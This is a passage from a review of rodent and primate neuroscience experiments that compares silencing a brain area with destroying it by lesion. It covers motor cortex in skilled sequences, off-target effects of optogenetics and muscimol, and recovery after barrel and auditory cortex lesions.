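Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues (2019), in *Disengagement of motor cortex from movement control during long-term learning*, varied the amount of training while keeping the task and the silencing method the same. Mice pushed a joystick into a target zone after a tone, in 100 trials a day for 60 days. They reached their expert level after 23 days on average. On test days, the researchers used light to silence motor cortex on both sides in about 12% of trials. On control days, they aimed the light at the metal bar that held the mouse's head.

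| Stage of training | Days | Effect of silencing motor cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 4–8 | Mice often failed to move the joystick, usually missed the target when they did, and sometimes lost their grip |
| Middle | 20–25 | Mice failed more often and moved more slowly, but most effects were smaller than before |
| Late | 61–69 | Mice succeeded in almost all trials, with no significant change in their movements |

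The effect of the light shrank even in mice that had not experienced it before. Learning to cope with the light therefore cannot fully explain the decline, though it might have contributed in the mice that took part in more than one stage. Mice also stopped performing when they were no longer thirsty, so the late movements were not mindless habits.

In five other mice, Hwang and colleagues recorded motor cortex neurons throughout the 60 days. The pattern of activity became more consistent from trial to trial as the mice approached expert level, then became more variable, although the movements stayed as consistent as before. This fits the idea that the expert movement no longer depended on a particular pattern in motor cortex.

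The late result is hard to reconcile with Otchy and colleagues' explanation, because the silencing was sudden and the downstream circuits kept working without time to adjust. Silencing may have removed less excitation from those circuits by then, because movement-related neurons in motor cortex had gradually become less active over the 60 days. Hwang and colleagues did not measure the downstream effect, and they acknowledge that even the early deficit could reflect a permissive role.

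A lack of practice alone also cannot explain the rats' failure under muscimol. The mice had done about 6,000 trials by day 60, fewer than most rats needed just to learn the two-press task. A trial may not represent the same amount of learning in both species, and the light silenced motor cortex for one trial at a time whereas muscimol silenced it for hours, but the rats were still well practised.

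A later experiment suggests that how consistently an animal makes a movement matters more than how long it has trained. Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement of Motor Cortex during Long-Term Learning Tracks the Performance Level*, trained mice to move a joystick forwards or downwards, depending on which way stripes drifted across a screen. After about 55 days, most mice moved more consistently in one direction than in the other. Silencing motor cortex in ten mice made them enter the wrong target significantly more often on trials that called for their less consistent movement, but not on trials that called for the more consistent one.

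The better movement still depended partly on motor cortex. In both directions, silencing made mice more likely to move too early or to reach no target. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* (Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, 2024) offers a reason why the handover should follow performance. In its model, the long-term circuit learns faster as the short-term circuit gets better at the task.

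### Rats that fail only when surprised

Most of these experiments test movements that the animal has repeated thousands of times. Lopes and colleagues suspected that such tests miss the situations in which a rat needs motor cortex most. They destroyed the forelimb area on both sides in 11 rats, gave them about four weeks to recover, and compared them with 11 controls. The rats crossed a row of raised steps in the dark to collect water. The researchers could secretly unlock a step so that it gave way under the rat's weight.

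Lesioned and control rats crossed stable steps equally fast and became equally good at crossing unstable ones. Both groups also adjusted their posture according to whether the steps had held on the previous two crossings.

The first time a step gave way, eight of the 11 lesioned rats responded mainly by halting, sometimes for several seconds, compared with one of the 11 controls (P = 0.009). The other controls investigated the step or quickly adjusted their movements and carried on. In three rats without lesions, electrodes over motor cortex recorded a large response about 70 milliseconds after the paw landed on an unstable step, before any visible correction.

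Each rat contributed only one event to the main comparison, because it could be surprised for the first time only once. The lesions also varied greatly in size, probably because the injection pipettes sometimes became blocked. That variation is informative, though, because the rats with the largest lesions typically halted, while those with the smallest reacted more like controls.

Lopes and colleagues propose that motor cortex in mammals originally helped older movement circuits respond to unexpected events. Whether or not that is right, their results show that a rat can perform normally after a lesion and still have lost an ability. The rats in the two-press task faced the same lever every day, with no surprises. They may have lost an ability that the task never required, but that would not mean motor cortex had been guiding their lever presses.

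### One sequence or many

Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, tested the effect of task and training more directly by using the same movements in different tasks. Their rats made three presses in a particular order on three levers for water. A rat never had to press the same lever twice in a row, so there were 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible sequences, and guessing would succeed 8.33% of the time. Barriers between the levers forced the rat to move its body clearly towards the one it had chosen, so a wrong press was more likely to be a wrong choice than a clumsy movement.

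Six rats practised only one sequence until they performed it quickly and smoothly. The researchers then destroyed motor cortex with a toxin, on one side first and on the other at least three weeks later. Success rates dropped when the rats returned to training, but five of the six recovered within a few days, and their speed and paw movements showed no significant change. The sixth rat had learned to reach the levers in a contorted posture, which may have needed finer control. Mizes and colleagues attributed the brief drop to the surgery and excluded the first two days from their main comparison.

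Seven other rats learned a flexible version of the task, in which the required sequence changed at random every six trials. For the first three trials, a light above each lever showed which one to press next, and for the other three the rat had to repeat the sequence from memory. After the same lesions, these rats did no better than chance with or without the lights. They improved slightly in the first week but had not returned to their earlier performance after a month of further training.

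The rats could still press individual levers normally, and most of their errors came from turning to the wrong one. Even when they pressed the right sequence, they moved more slowly and less consistently, much as they had early in training. The lesions therefore affected both how the rats chose the next movement and how they carried it out.

In a fourth session each night, the same seven rats practised one fixed sequence of three presses without cues. By the time of the lesions, they were as fast and successful at it as the rats that had practised nothing else, and had done a similar number of trials. After the lesions, the rats that had practised nothing else could still perform their sequence without motor cortex, but the seven fell to chance on this sequence too, and a month of retraining did not restore it.

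The groups were small and the researchers knew which rats were in which group, but one group fell to chance while the other kept nearly all of its skill. A difference that large would be hard to attribute to a general ability of rat brains to recover. The two groups also looked alike until the researchers removed motor cortex, so observers cannot tell from an expert rat's performance how its brain produces the movement.

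Mizes and colleagues cite a similar finding in mice by Arlt and colleagues (2022). Much of the cortex was dispensable for a simple navigation task, but several cortical areas were essential for the same task in mice that had previously learned a harder version.

### Why control moves only when the next step is predictable

To explain this result, Mizes and colleagues built an artificial neural network with two main modules, one representing motor cortex and the other the dorsolateral striatum, which the two-press skill also needs. Each module has 500 units whose activity feeds back into the module, so its output can depend on what has happened so far. Both send signals to a smaller brainstem module, which moves a point across a screen. The point must visit three targets, which stand in for the levers, in the right order.

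Both main modules receive information about the point's latest movement, but only the cortical module receives the cues. The striatal module also gets signals from the cortical one. The two modules adjust their connections to reduce different errors:

- cortical error = |v_target − v_total|²
- striatal error = r × |v_total − v_striatum|²

Here v_target is the velocity that would move the point towards the correct target, v_total is the velocity the whole network produces, and v_striatum is the velocity the brainstem module would produce from the striatal signals alone. The reward r is 1 after a successful trial and 0 after a failure.

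The cortical module learns from a direct correction, so it compensates for the rest of the network's errors. After a successful trial, the striatal module learns to reproduce by itself what the whole network did, without ever receiving the correct answer. Its error reaches zero only when it can produce the entire movement without help, so learning gradually shifts control to the striatal module.

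This works only if the movement so far determines what comes next. Suppose the point has visited the right target and then the centre one. A network that practises only right–centre–left will always go left next, so the striatal module can learn to do the same. In the cued task, the network will go left in half of the successful trials and right in the other half. If −1 means moving left at full speed and +1 means moving right at full speed, the single output with the smallest average squared error is 0, which leaves the point still.

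Combined training impairs the fixed sequence for the same reason. If half of the successful trials are fixed and half are cued, the next movement is to the left in 75% of them. The best single output is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1) = −0.5, or half speed to the left. The cortical module can supply the difference between this output and the movement needed in each trial, but without it, the striatal module can produce only this average output.

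The simulations matched the pattern in the rats. When Mizes and colleagues set the cortical module's outputs to zero, networks trained on one sequence still performed it, but those trained on the cued task or on both tasks failed.

That agreement depends on assumptions they built into the model, as they acknowledge. If the striatal module received the cues as input, or represented fixed and cued trials differently, it could learn both tasks. The group's earlier recordings provide some evidence for the assumptions, since activity in the dorsolateral striatum was similar in the two kinds of trial and depended little on which lever the rat pressed. Mizes and colleagues did not test the model's prediction that a second task would not interfere if it used different movements, such as nose pokes instead of lever presses.

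### Lasting deficits in skilled and unskilled actions

In *Motor cortex is responsible for motoric dynamics in striatum*, Nicholas and Yttri (2024) destroyed motor cortex on both sides in mice and recorded activity in the striatum. The mice had lasting deficits in both skilled and unskilled actions. The deficits in unskilled actions suggest that motor cortex matters for more than dexterous, flexible or newly learned movements.

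The choice of task can probably explain the deficits in skilled movements, since reaching accurately for a target depends on motor cortex in other experiments too. It explains the deficits in unskilled movements less easily, because Mizes and colleagues' rats pressed single levers normally after their lesions and Guo and colleagues' mice groomed normally during silencing. However, untrained actions can also be demanding. Lopes and colleagues' rats walked normally until a step gave way, so a walking test that required sudden changes might have revealed a deficit much sooner.

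Species is a weaker explanation because it cannot account for all the results. Mice and rats may differ in how much they need motor cortex, but Hwang and colleagues also studied mice, and their mice eventually managed without it.

The same animal can also look normal or impaired depending on what is measured. Lopes and colleagues gave a few rats much larger lesions, extending well beyond the forelimb area. These rats crossed the stable steps as quickly as controls, but in the fourth training session their hind paws slipped about 0.32 times per crossing, compared with 0.07 for controls. However, Kawai and colleagues and Mizes and colleagues compared detailed paw movements and still found the practised skill largely unchanged, so the disagreement is unlikely to come only from cruder measurements in the rats.

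Harder tasks and more sensitive measures together are the best current explanation, but for the unskilled actions this is still a guess. A stronger test would be to train mice on one fixed sequence, destroy their motor cortex, and then measure both that sequence and untrained movements in the same animals.

### Motor cortex within a single movement

Dragoi, Loschinskey and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic engagement of the motor cortex in controlling movement*, report that the involvement of motor cortex can switch on and off within a movement that looks continuous. In their mice, motor cortex stayed involved while the animal was uncertain about how its actions and sensations were related, and quickly dropped out once the outcome became predictable. Mizes and colleagues found a similar change, but over weeks of training.

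Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment that also supports this view. Silencing motor cortex impaired a mouse's whole-body turns when a sensory stimulus prompted them, but not when the mouse turned spontaneously. The movement was similar in both cases, so the effect of silencing depended on what prompted the turn.

*Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* (2026) compares mice with macaques to test whether the apparent difference between rodents and monkeys comes from comparing broad reaching movements with fine grasping. It concludes that motor cortex has a similar role in grasping in both. If so, the species differences Ferrier warned about would partly reflect differences in the tasks studied.

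Training may also change different cells in motor cortex differently. *Corticothalamic neurons in motor cortex have a permissive role in motor execution* (2025) examines neurons that project to the thalamus in mice. These neurons become less active during a forelimb movement, and the drop grows with training. Activating them with light impaired the movement, especially in better-trained mice. Neurons that project to the spinal cord showed the opposite pattern, becoming more closely tied to the movement with training.

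The title uses "permissive" in a different sense from Otchy and colleagues, because here the neurons permit the movement by falling quiet. The result also complicates the idea that motor cortex just becomes uninvolved in a skill with practice. In Hwang and colleagues' mice, silencing motor cortex did less harm as training went on, whereas exciting these neurons did more. An area the animal no longer needs for a movement may still be able to disrupt it, as the light experiments in the lever-pressing rats also suggested.

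### A mismatch within one animal

Differences in task and training explain many of the conflicts between experiments, but much less of why suddenly silencing an area and destroying it have different effects. The table compares these effects in motor cortex.

| Behaviour | Sudden silencing | Permanent lesion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a pellet | Mice freeze or do not start | Rats have lasting trouble grasping | Guo and colleagues; Lopes and colleagues |
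| Pushing a joystick, after 60 days of training | Mice succeed | Not part of the experiment | Hwang and colleagues |
| One fixed three-lever sequence | Not part of the experiment | Most rats succeed within days | Mizes and colleagues |
| Three-lever sequences with changing cues | Not part of the experiment | Rats fall to chance | Mizes and colleagues |
| Two presses, 700 milliseconds apart | Rats fail | Rats succeed | Otchy and colleagues; Kawai and colleagues |

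Only the last row contains a clear reversal on a single task. One rat, Kansas, showed this reversal when it received muscimol and later a lesion. The lever, the required interval and the rat's training history were the same for both tests. Kansas was already an expert when it received muscimol and had no practice in the ten days after the lesion, which is evidence against the idea that the skill stopped depending on motor cortex between the tests.

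The network built by Mizes and colleagues has the same limitation. They set all the cortical module's outputs to zero at once, as suddenly as a drug would, and gave the rest of the network no time to recover. Networks trained on a single sequence still performed it immediately. The model therefore reproduces the lesion result but would wrongly predict that an expert rat should perform well under muscimol. This is partly because the researchers penalised strong signals from the cortical module to the striatal one during training, which encouraged the striatal module to become independent of cortical input. According to Otchy and colleagues, the sudden loss of that input is what disables the circuits downstream.

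Task and training can help predict which behaviours will show a mismatch between silencing and removal, since a behaviour can survive a lesion only if the rest of the brain can produce it. They cannot explain why Kansas failed with most of its motor cortex still working and succeeded after losing it. The rest of its brain must have differed between the two tests, either because disabled circuits had recovered or because spare ones had taken over.

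## Does silencing one area disturb activity elsewhere?

Otchy and colleagues' explanation for Kansas holds only if silencing motor cortex disturbs circuits that the drug never reached. Researchers often call such disturbances off-target, but they use the word for three problems, each of which needs its own measurement.

| Problem | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The drug or light reaches neighbouring tissue | Tracing the drug or light, or deliberately aiming it at the neighbouring tissue |
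| Neurons around the target fire differently because its signals have changed | Recording near the target, where the drug or light is too weak to act |
| A distant circuit stops doing something it could do without the target | Recording from that circuit during the behaviour, and showing that it can do the job alone |

Otchy and colleagues focus on distant circuits, describing indirect effects on "the independent functions of downstream circuits". This is the hardest of the three claims to prove because it requires those functions to be independent.

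### Drug and light outside the target

Researchers can see where muscimol spreads by using a fluorescent version of the drug. In *Auditory cortex controls sound-driven innate defense behaviour through corticofugal projections*, researchers injected 100 to 150 nanolitres of it into the brains of mice and found that it had spread about a millimetre sideways. Otchy and colleagues injected a similar volume of muscimol into their rats but traced a separate dye rather than the drug itself.

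To measure how far light spreads through the brain, Li and colleagues shone a laser for ten minutes on mouse cortex containing a fluorescent protein, then measured how much the protein had faded at each point. Blue light fell to half its strength 135 micrometres to the side of the beam's centre and 300 micrometres below the surface. Orange light penetrated almost three times as deep and lit 28 times the volume.

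Researchers can also test the neighbouring tissue directly. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026) describes placing light-delivering implants on the brain's surface in six mice and a millimetre deeper in seven others. If only the shallow implants change the animals' choices, silencing the deeper tissue cannot be the reason.

Laser light delivered to the brain can reach the animal's eyes from inside its head. *Protocol for minimizing off-target neuronal activation during optical stimulation in vivo* (2026) reports that this light strongly activated visual cortex, and that a dim grey screen prevented the activation by adapting the retina to light. Boyden, Allen and Singer, in *Principles of designing interpretable optogenetic behavior experiments*, list heat and the light-sensitive proteins as other sources of side effects.

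### Neighbours that lose their input

Li and colleagues found that silencing spreads well beyond the light because neighbouring neurons lose their usual input. Several measurements support that explanation. Blue and orange light silenced similar areas of cortex, although orange light travelled much further. Around the lit spot, excitatory and inhibitory neurons reduced their firing by similar proportions. Stray light would have made the inhibitory neurons fire more, because they carried the light-sensitive protein. The silencing also took about 10 milliseconds longer to appear 2 millimetres away than at the centre.

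With most methods, when firing fell by 90% at the centre, it still fell by half as much more than a millimetre away. Li and colleagues reduced this distance to about half a millimetre by giving the light-sensitive protein only to inhibitory neurons in a small patch. They warn that silencing one area could impair a behaviour by spreading to a neighbouring area that matters, so that the wrong area seems responsible. They suggest silencing many points in turn and using the known spread to work out which area is responsible.

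Silencing some neurons does not always make their neighbours fire less. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021) recorded from two monkeys that released a lever when they saw a striped pattern. On half of the trials, light from a fibre in primary visual cortex silenced excitatory neurons for 300 milliseconds. Firing near the fibre fell by about a quarter. In most sessions, the researchers also recorded from a second site about 300 micrometres away.

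They found 214 single neurons or small clusters there that responded differently to the pattern when the light was on. At every level of contrast, 42.5% of these fired less and 8.9% fired more. The other 48.6% fired more at some contrasts and less at others.

Stray light is an unlikely cause. Neurons that fired less at the second site took 93 milliseconds to do so, compared with 31 milliseconds near the fibre. Stray light should also have silenced neurons at the second site whether or not the screen showed a pattern, but the light had no detectable effect there when the screen was blank.

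Andrei and colleagues explain the mixture with a simple model. A neuron receives excitation from the eye's pathway, plus excitation and inhibition from its neighbours. Silencing the neighbours removes some of both, so the neuron fires less if it loses more excitation than inhibition, and more if it loses more inhibition. The model reproduced all four patterns when the researchers varied only how strongly the neighbours' input depended on contrast.

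The effect on behaviour was also mixed. Across sessions and contrasts, the light significantly impaired detection in 31.6% of cases and improved it in 26.3%. The researchers then sorted the sessions by what the neighbouring neurons did:

- In ten sessions, more than half of the affected neurons fired less at every contrast. The monkeys reported the faintest pattern in 9.3% of trials with light and 19.5% without it (P = 0.04).
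- In the other 11 sessions, the changes were more varied, and the light had no significant effect on detection of the faintest pattern (P = 0.40).

Andrei and colleagues conclude that silencing impairs behaviour consistently only when the surrounding neurons also fire less. The evidence is weak. A significant effect in one group and none in the other does not establish that the groups differ. The sorting into groups was also sensitive to how many neurons were recorded, since sessions with more recorded neurons tended to contain a smaller share that simply fired less.

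The strength of the silencing may matter too. De, El-Shamayleh and Horwitz silenced the same area by activating its inhibitory neurons, and the monkeys lost much of their visual sensitivity (*Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex by optogenetic stimulation*, 2020).

If Andrei and colleagues are right, side effects can also hide an area's contribution. Silencing part of an important area might produce no deficit because some of its neighbours become more active. Otchy and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake.

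### Two pathways with the same side effect

A silencing tool can also disturb the area where the silenced pathway ends. The nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum that influences how vigorously an animal seeks rewards, receives excitation from the thalamus and the amygdala, among other areas. In *Off-Target Influences of Arch-Mediated Axon Terminal Inhibition on Network Activity and Behavior*, Lafferty and Britt (2020) tried to find out what each of these two pathways contributes.

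Researchers trained mice to press a lever for sugar water. The mice carried ArchT, a protein that pumps protons out of a cell under light, in neurons of either the thalamus or the amygdala. The researchers shone light into the accumbens to silence only the ends of these neurons' fibres there. Silencing either pathway made the mice press the lever more. In sessions without rewards, the light also made both groups press a second lever more often, even though that lever had never produced anything.

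To check whether the two pathways do the same job, Lafferty and Britt recorded from slices of accumbens. The light weakened the signals produced by stimulating the incoming fibres, as intended. But pumping out protons makes the tiny nerve endings alkaline, and they also released more excitatory transmitter spontaneously. Local inhibitory neurons fired more. A drug that blocks one type of receptor for these neurons' inhibitory transmitter partly restored the weakened signals, although the researchers tested this in only three neurons. Excitatory nerve endings from many sources carry these receptors, so silencing one pathway could weaken the others too.

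The researchers then silenced the cell bodies in the thalamus or amygdala instead, choosing only neurons that project to the accumbens. The two pathways now had different effects:

| Pathway | Light on nerve endings in the accumbens | Light on cell bodies |
|---|---|---|
| From the thalamus | More presses for sugar water; more presses on the useless lever when rewards stopped | More presses and more visits to the food port while rewards were available |
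| From the amygdala | The same as for the thalamus | More presses on the useless lever when rewards stopped |

Comparing two pathways was much more informative than tracing the light, which would have missed this problem because the light and the protein were both where the researchers wanted them. It is less certain that the inhibitory neurons caused the shared behaviour, because the recordings came from brain slices, not from mice pressing levers. Silencing cell bodies also has a drawback, because their fibres may branch to other areas as well.

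This particular side effect cannot explain Kansas, since muscimol does not pump protons out of nerve endings.

### Premotor cortex while motor cortex is silent

Muscimol in motor cortex changes activity in distant areas. For *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* (2021), Moreau-Debord, Serrano and colleagues implanted electrodes in the ventral premotor cortex on both sides of the brain in two monkeys. This area helps to control grasping and is closely connected with motor cortex. The monkeys used one hand and then the other to pick a food pellet out of a slot between thumb and index finger.

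In 13 experiments, the researchers injected muscimol into the hand area of the left motor cortex. Half an hour later, the right hand was slow and clumsy, but the monkeys could still complete some trials. After three hours they could not do the task with that hand, and by the next day they had recovered. The researchers recorded continuously from before the injection until the end of the half-hour test, so they could follow 232 individual neurons.

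Many of these neurons changed, in both hemispheres:

- **Left premotor cortex**, on the injected side, mostly became less active. A quarter of the neurons that had fired in a burst while the left hand grasped, or began to do so after the injection, lost that burst.
- **Right premotor cortex** became more active towards the end of a grasp with the impaired right hand. Of the neurons with a burst during that movement before or after the injection, 30% had one only afterwards.
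- **On both sides**, neurons reached their peak activity at different moments in the grasp than before. These shifts were much larger than in an hour-long session without muscimol.

The drug is very unlikely to have leaked into the opposite hemisphere. It seems to have stayed mainly within the hand area on the injected side, because the monkeys still moved their upper arms and faces without obvious difficulty. Muscle recordings ruled out hidden movements of the resting arm.

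However, the changes in premotor cortex did not match the deficit. On the injected side, activity fell more when the monkeys used the left hand than when they used the right. Yet the left hand moved at its usual speed, with normal muscle activity. Neurons in an area can therefore fire quite differently without any measurable loss of the behaviour the area helps to control.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in trials with the impaired hand, because premotor neurons may have fired differently in response to the monkey's fumbling with the pellet. Moreau-Debord and colleagues suggest that the extra activity in the right hemisphere might be an error signal, produced when the monkey saw or felt that the grasp had failed.

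Briefer silencing can reduce this problem. In *Hierarchy between forelimb premotor and primary motor cortices* (2025), researchers silenced one forelimb area for 50 milliseconds at a time while mice reached, and recorded from another forelimb area. Changes in the second area within the first few milliseconds come too early to be reactions to disrupted movement.

Distant effects vary widely in size. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026) reports that exciting small groups of neurons in visual cortex made some neurons more active and others less active, up to millimetres away. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which silencing a frontal motor area on one side of the mouse brain had little effect on the other side, despite abundant connections between them. They also cite work showing that silencing the thalamus made cortical activity collapse.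 Wiring alone poorly predicts how much a sudden loss of input will disrupt a circuit.

### Why a changed recording is not enough

Any area that contributes to a behaviour does so by changing activity somewhere else, so silencing it will change activity downstream whether it instructs the behaviour or only permits it. *Dissection of brain-wide resting-state and functional somatosensory circuits by fMRI* reports that, in brain scans of mice, silencing the part of cortex that receives touch signals from the forelimb abolished responses to touch in motor cortex and part of the thalamus. The simplest interpretation is that these areas normally get touch information from the silenced cortex. The scans would look the same if the areas had another source but could not use it after the sudden disturbance.

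A circuit can still work when its activity is unusual. In *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, researchers silenced inhibitory neurons in the HVC of zebra finches. Even after the birds fully recovered their song, spontaneous firing remained lower than normal in HVC and higher than normal in RA.

Otchy and colleagues' claim therefore needs evidence that silencing disturbs the downstream circuit and that this circuit can produce the behaviour without the silenced area. The amount of such evidence varies across three cases.

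| Silenced area and behaviour | Recorded disturbance elsewhere | Behaviour after permanent loss of the area |
|---|---|---|
| Nif, adult finch song | Yes, in HVC straight after a lesion | Close to normal on the second day |
| Rat motor cortex, two timed presses | Nobody recorded downstream | Normal at the first test, about ten days later |
| Monkey motor cortex, picking up a pellet | Yes, in premotor cortex on both sides | Fine control of the fingers suffers |

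The monkeys show why both are necessary. The silencing clearly disturbed their premotor cortex, but permanent damage to motor cortex also impairs fine finger movements. There is therefore little reason to think that premotor cortex could have guided the fingers normally even if the silencing had not disturbed it.

The finches meet both conditions, although the evidence that HVC can manage without Nif comes from birds tested two days after the lesion. A supporter of the takeover view could argue that HVC or its other inputs had changed by then, but experiments in intact birds make this less likely. When Trusel and colleagues used light to excite the HVC neurons that project to RA, the birds broke off their song, whereas exciting Nif's nerve endings in HVC had not changed it. The song therefore seems to depend on HVC's own activity from moment to moment. However, exciting HVC's output neurons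 directly probably disturbs HVC more than exciting one of its inputs, so the comparison is imperfect.

For the rats, the obvious place to record now is the dorsolateral striatum. A general drop in its activity under muscimol would fit either view, so it would be more useful to test whether its neurons still respond normally to the thalamus. If they stopped doing so under muscimol, but responded normally again ten days after a lesion without any practice, this would strongly support Otchy and colleagues' view. If they responded normally while the rat failed, the failure would have to come from another circuit or from the loss of something motor cortex itself contributes.

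## Does recovery need practice, and does it last?

Few experiments record from the downstream circuits, but there are two more ways to tell homeostatic regulation from compensation using behaviour alone. One is to prevent an animal from practising after it loses an area and see whether it still recovers. The other, which requires a reversible method, is to keep the area silent until the animal recovers, let the area work again, and then silence it for single trials to see whether the deficit returns.

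| Test | Homeostatic regulation | Compensation by another circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The animal rests after the loss | It recovers with time | It usually recovers only with practice |
| The area works again, then goes silent for single trials | No deficit, as long as the downstream neurons keep their adjustment | A deficit if the animal has gone back to relying on the area, none if it has switched for good |

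Both predictions have exceptions. After the lesion, the rats kept their lever-pressing skill and the finches kept their song without practising. This fits homeostatic regulation, but a spare circuit that had already learned the skill would not need practice either. Homeostatic regulation could also depend on practice, as it does in Otchy and colleagues' model of HVC, in which neurons adjust only after a run through the song.

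### One bad session before recovery

Hong, Lacefield and colleagues (2018), in *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex*, controlled how soon mice returned to a task after a barrel cortex lesion. Barrel cortex is the part of touch cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, and each large whisker has its own cluster of neurons there, called a barrel. The mice did the task in the dark with a single whisker. A mouse held down a lever to start a trial, and a pole then moved either within reach of the whisker or away from it. The mouse earned water by releasing the lever when it felt the pole. If it released the lever when the pole was out of reach, it had to wait before the next trial.

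Silencing barrel cortex with light blocked about 95% of the firing of its excitatory neurons. Ten mice then made more mistakes but still did better than chance. They moved the whisker less vigorously, so it touched the pole less often and less firmly. They also needed a stronger touch to respond.

The researchers removed barrel cortex by suction in 11 other mice and tested them a day later. These mice were impaired too. Their performance stayed low throughout the first session, but it was high from the start of the second, when it matched its level before the lesion. When the researchers cut off the remaining whisker, performance fell to chance, so the mice had not switched to another sense.

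Another eight mice rested for three days after the same lesion. If time alone were enough, and mice recovered as fast as the finches, whose song was close to normal on the second day, these mice should have recovered by then. Instead, they did about as poorly in their first session as the mice tested after one day, and then recovered more slowly. The lesions were similar in size in the two groups. Returning to the task therefore seems to have triggered the recovery, and returning early seems to have helped.

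Homeostatic regulation that depends on time alone does not easily explain this result. The result fits regulation in which downstream neurons adjust only when the animal uses them, and it also fits compensation. Ordinary relearning explains it poorly, because one session of mostly unchanged performance was enough for recovery. Hong and colleagues consider both redundancy and a temporary disruption of other structures, and think the partial deficit and sudden recovery point towards disruption. Barrel cortex sends steady activity to several structures beneath the cortex, which also receive whisker signals by other routes.

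Those structures can evidently learn the task without barrel cortex. Nine of 14 mice that lost it before training learned to detect the pole, compared with 11 of 17 intact mice, and the two groups took about equally long. The lever-pressing rats, by contrast, never mastered their task without motor cortex. Removing the barrel cortex in the other hemisphere as well did not bring the deficit back, so it had not taken over the task.

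Recovery failed in eight mice whose lesions also damaged the dorsolateral striatum, the area that the rats' lever-pressing skill depends on. Mice with an intact barrel cortex may also need the striatum, but the researchers did not damage it in such mice, so this result does not show that the striatum had taken over.

### A deficit that practice did not remove

Whether mice recover from a barrel cortex lesion also depends on what they have to do with the whisker. In *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance*, Ryan, Laughton and colleagues (2022) made much smaller lesions, about the size of two barrels, or roughly 12,300 neurons. They lesioned awake mice by focusing an infrared laser for 10 to 20 seconds through a window already implanted in the skull. The mice had no surgery to recover from, so most started the task within half an hour.

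Some mice had to tell where the pole was. They earned water for licking when it stood in one of several nearer positions, but not when it was further away. The whisker often touched the pole in both cases, so noticing a touch was not enough. Other mice only had to detect the pole, which they reported by licking a single spout or, in a harder version, by waiting and then choosing between two spouts.

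| Task, with seven mice in each comparison | Correct before the lesion | Correct on the day of the lesion | Later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the pole | 74% | 62% | 60% in the third session |
| Detecting the pole, one spout | 87% | 83% | Not significantly different from before by the second session |
| Detecting the pole, two spouts and a delay | 74% | 70% | 78% in the second session |

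The figures for locating the pole include only trials in which the whisker touched it. After the lesion, these mice licked at almost any touch, and wrong licks at the distant positions rose from 29% to 70%. They moved the whisker as before and touched the pole about as often, so weaker whisker movements cannot explain the errors. Similar lesions in visual cortex had no effect.

When Ryan and colleagues then moved the far positions out of reach, so that detecting a touch was enough, the same mice immediately improved from 58% to 89% correct. The mice could still feel the pole and follow the rules, but could no longer use the whisker to judge the pole's position accurately.

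The lesion probably did more than cause a general, temporary disturbance, which should have faded as quickly in the location task as in the detection tasks. The better explanation is that the destroyed barrels supplied information about position that the rest of the brain could not easily replace. Detecting a touch needs less information, which other circuits can supply.

Ryan and colleagues call the deficit permanent, but they tested the location task for only three sessions after the lesion. Newsome and colleagues' first monkey needed up to a week of daily practice to recover its motion vision, so the mice might have improved with more time. *Deficits in Behavioral Functions of Intact Barrel Cortex* reports a longer-lasting whisker deficit in rats that used their whiskers to judge whether they could cross a gap. A week after losing barrel cortex on one side, rats relying on the affected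 whiskers crossed gaps 3 to 4 centimetres narrower than before.

### Four hours after a lesion, or four hours of silence

If recovery depends only on how long an area has been inactive, long silencing and a lesion should have the same effect after the same amount of time. *Auditory Cortex Contributes to Discrimination of Pure Tones* (O'Sullivan, Weible and Wehr, 2019) compared the two in mice that had learned to lick a left port after a low tone and a right port after a high one. The tones were more than an octave and a half apart, so they were easy to distinguish.

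The researchers implanted optical fibres or electrodes before training. They could then silence auditory cortex on both sides by using light to drive its inhibitory neurons, or destroy much of it by passing a current for 45 seconds. The lesioned mice were disoriented for an hour or two and returned to the task after about four hours.

| What happened to auditory cortex | Mice | Correct without silencing, or before the lesion | Correct during silencing, or after the lesion |
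|---|---|---|---|
| Silenced during the tone, on a tenth of trials | 9 | 90% | 75% |
| Silenced for four hours and throughout the test | 5 | 93% | 77% |
| Partly destroyed about four hours before the test | 5 | 96% | 96% |

Other mice alternated between blocks of 20 trials with and without light. Performance fell by 12 percentage points on the first silenced trial, improved substantially on the second, and then stayed below normal. When the researchers lengthened the blocks to 200 trials, or about 20 minutes, the mice did not improve further.

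Slonina and colleagues point out that rewarding correct answers during silencing lets an animal learn another way to solve the task, whereas rewarding at random gives it less opportunity. O'Sullivan and colleagues gave random rewards when they silenced the area on single trials, but normal rewards during the blocks. The mice did not fully recover even in the blocks, where the rewards gave them useful feedback.

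O'Sullivan and colleagues argue that this appears to rule out homeostatic regulation. If losing the cortex's activity had triggered an adjustment that restored the lesioned mice's behaviour within four hours, four hours of silencing should have triggered it too. They suggest that injury itself starts a rapid compensatory process, or makes the brain switch to another circuit.

However, the light and the lesions removed different amounts of activity. The steady light used for single trials cut the neurons' responses to tones from 10.4 to 1.5 spikes a second. For longer silencing, the researchers used light that flickered 100 times a second, which only halved spontaneous firing, from 1.8 to 0.9 spikes a second. They checked its effect over 100-second periods, not four hours. The lesions destroyed 57% of auditory cortex on average, and the surviving tissue may have been enough for such an easy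 task.

The brain may also ignore a damaged area that sends no signals more easily than a working area that sends poor ones. Slonina and colleagues suggest that other areas may treat the activity remaining during silencing as valid input, even if it carries little information about the sound. O'Sullivan and colleagues similarly suggest that an alternative circuit may be able to distinguish the tones, but that the brain ignores it while auditory cortex still provides some activity to base a choice on. If so, the lesioned mice did better because they had lost a misleading signal, and no special effect of injury is needed to explain the difference.

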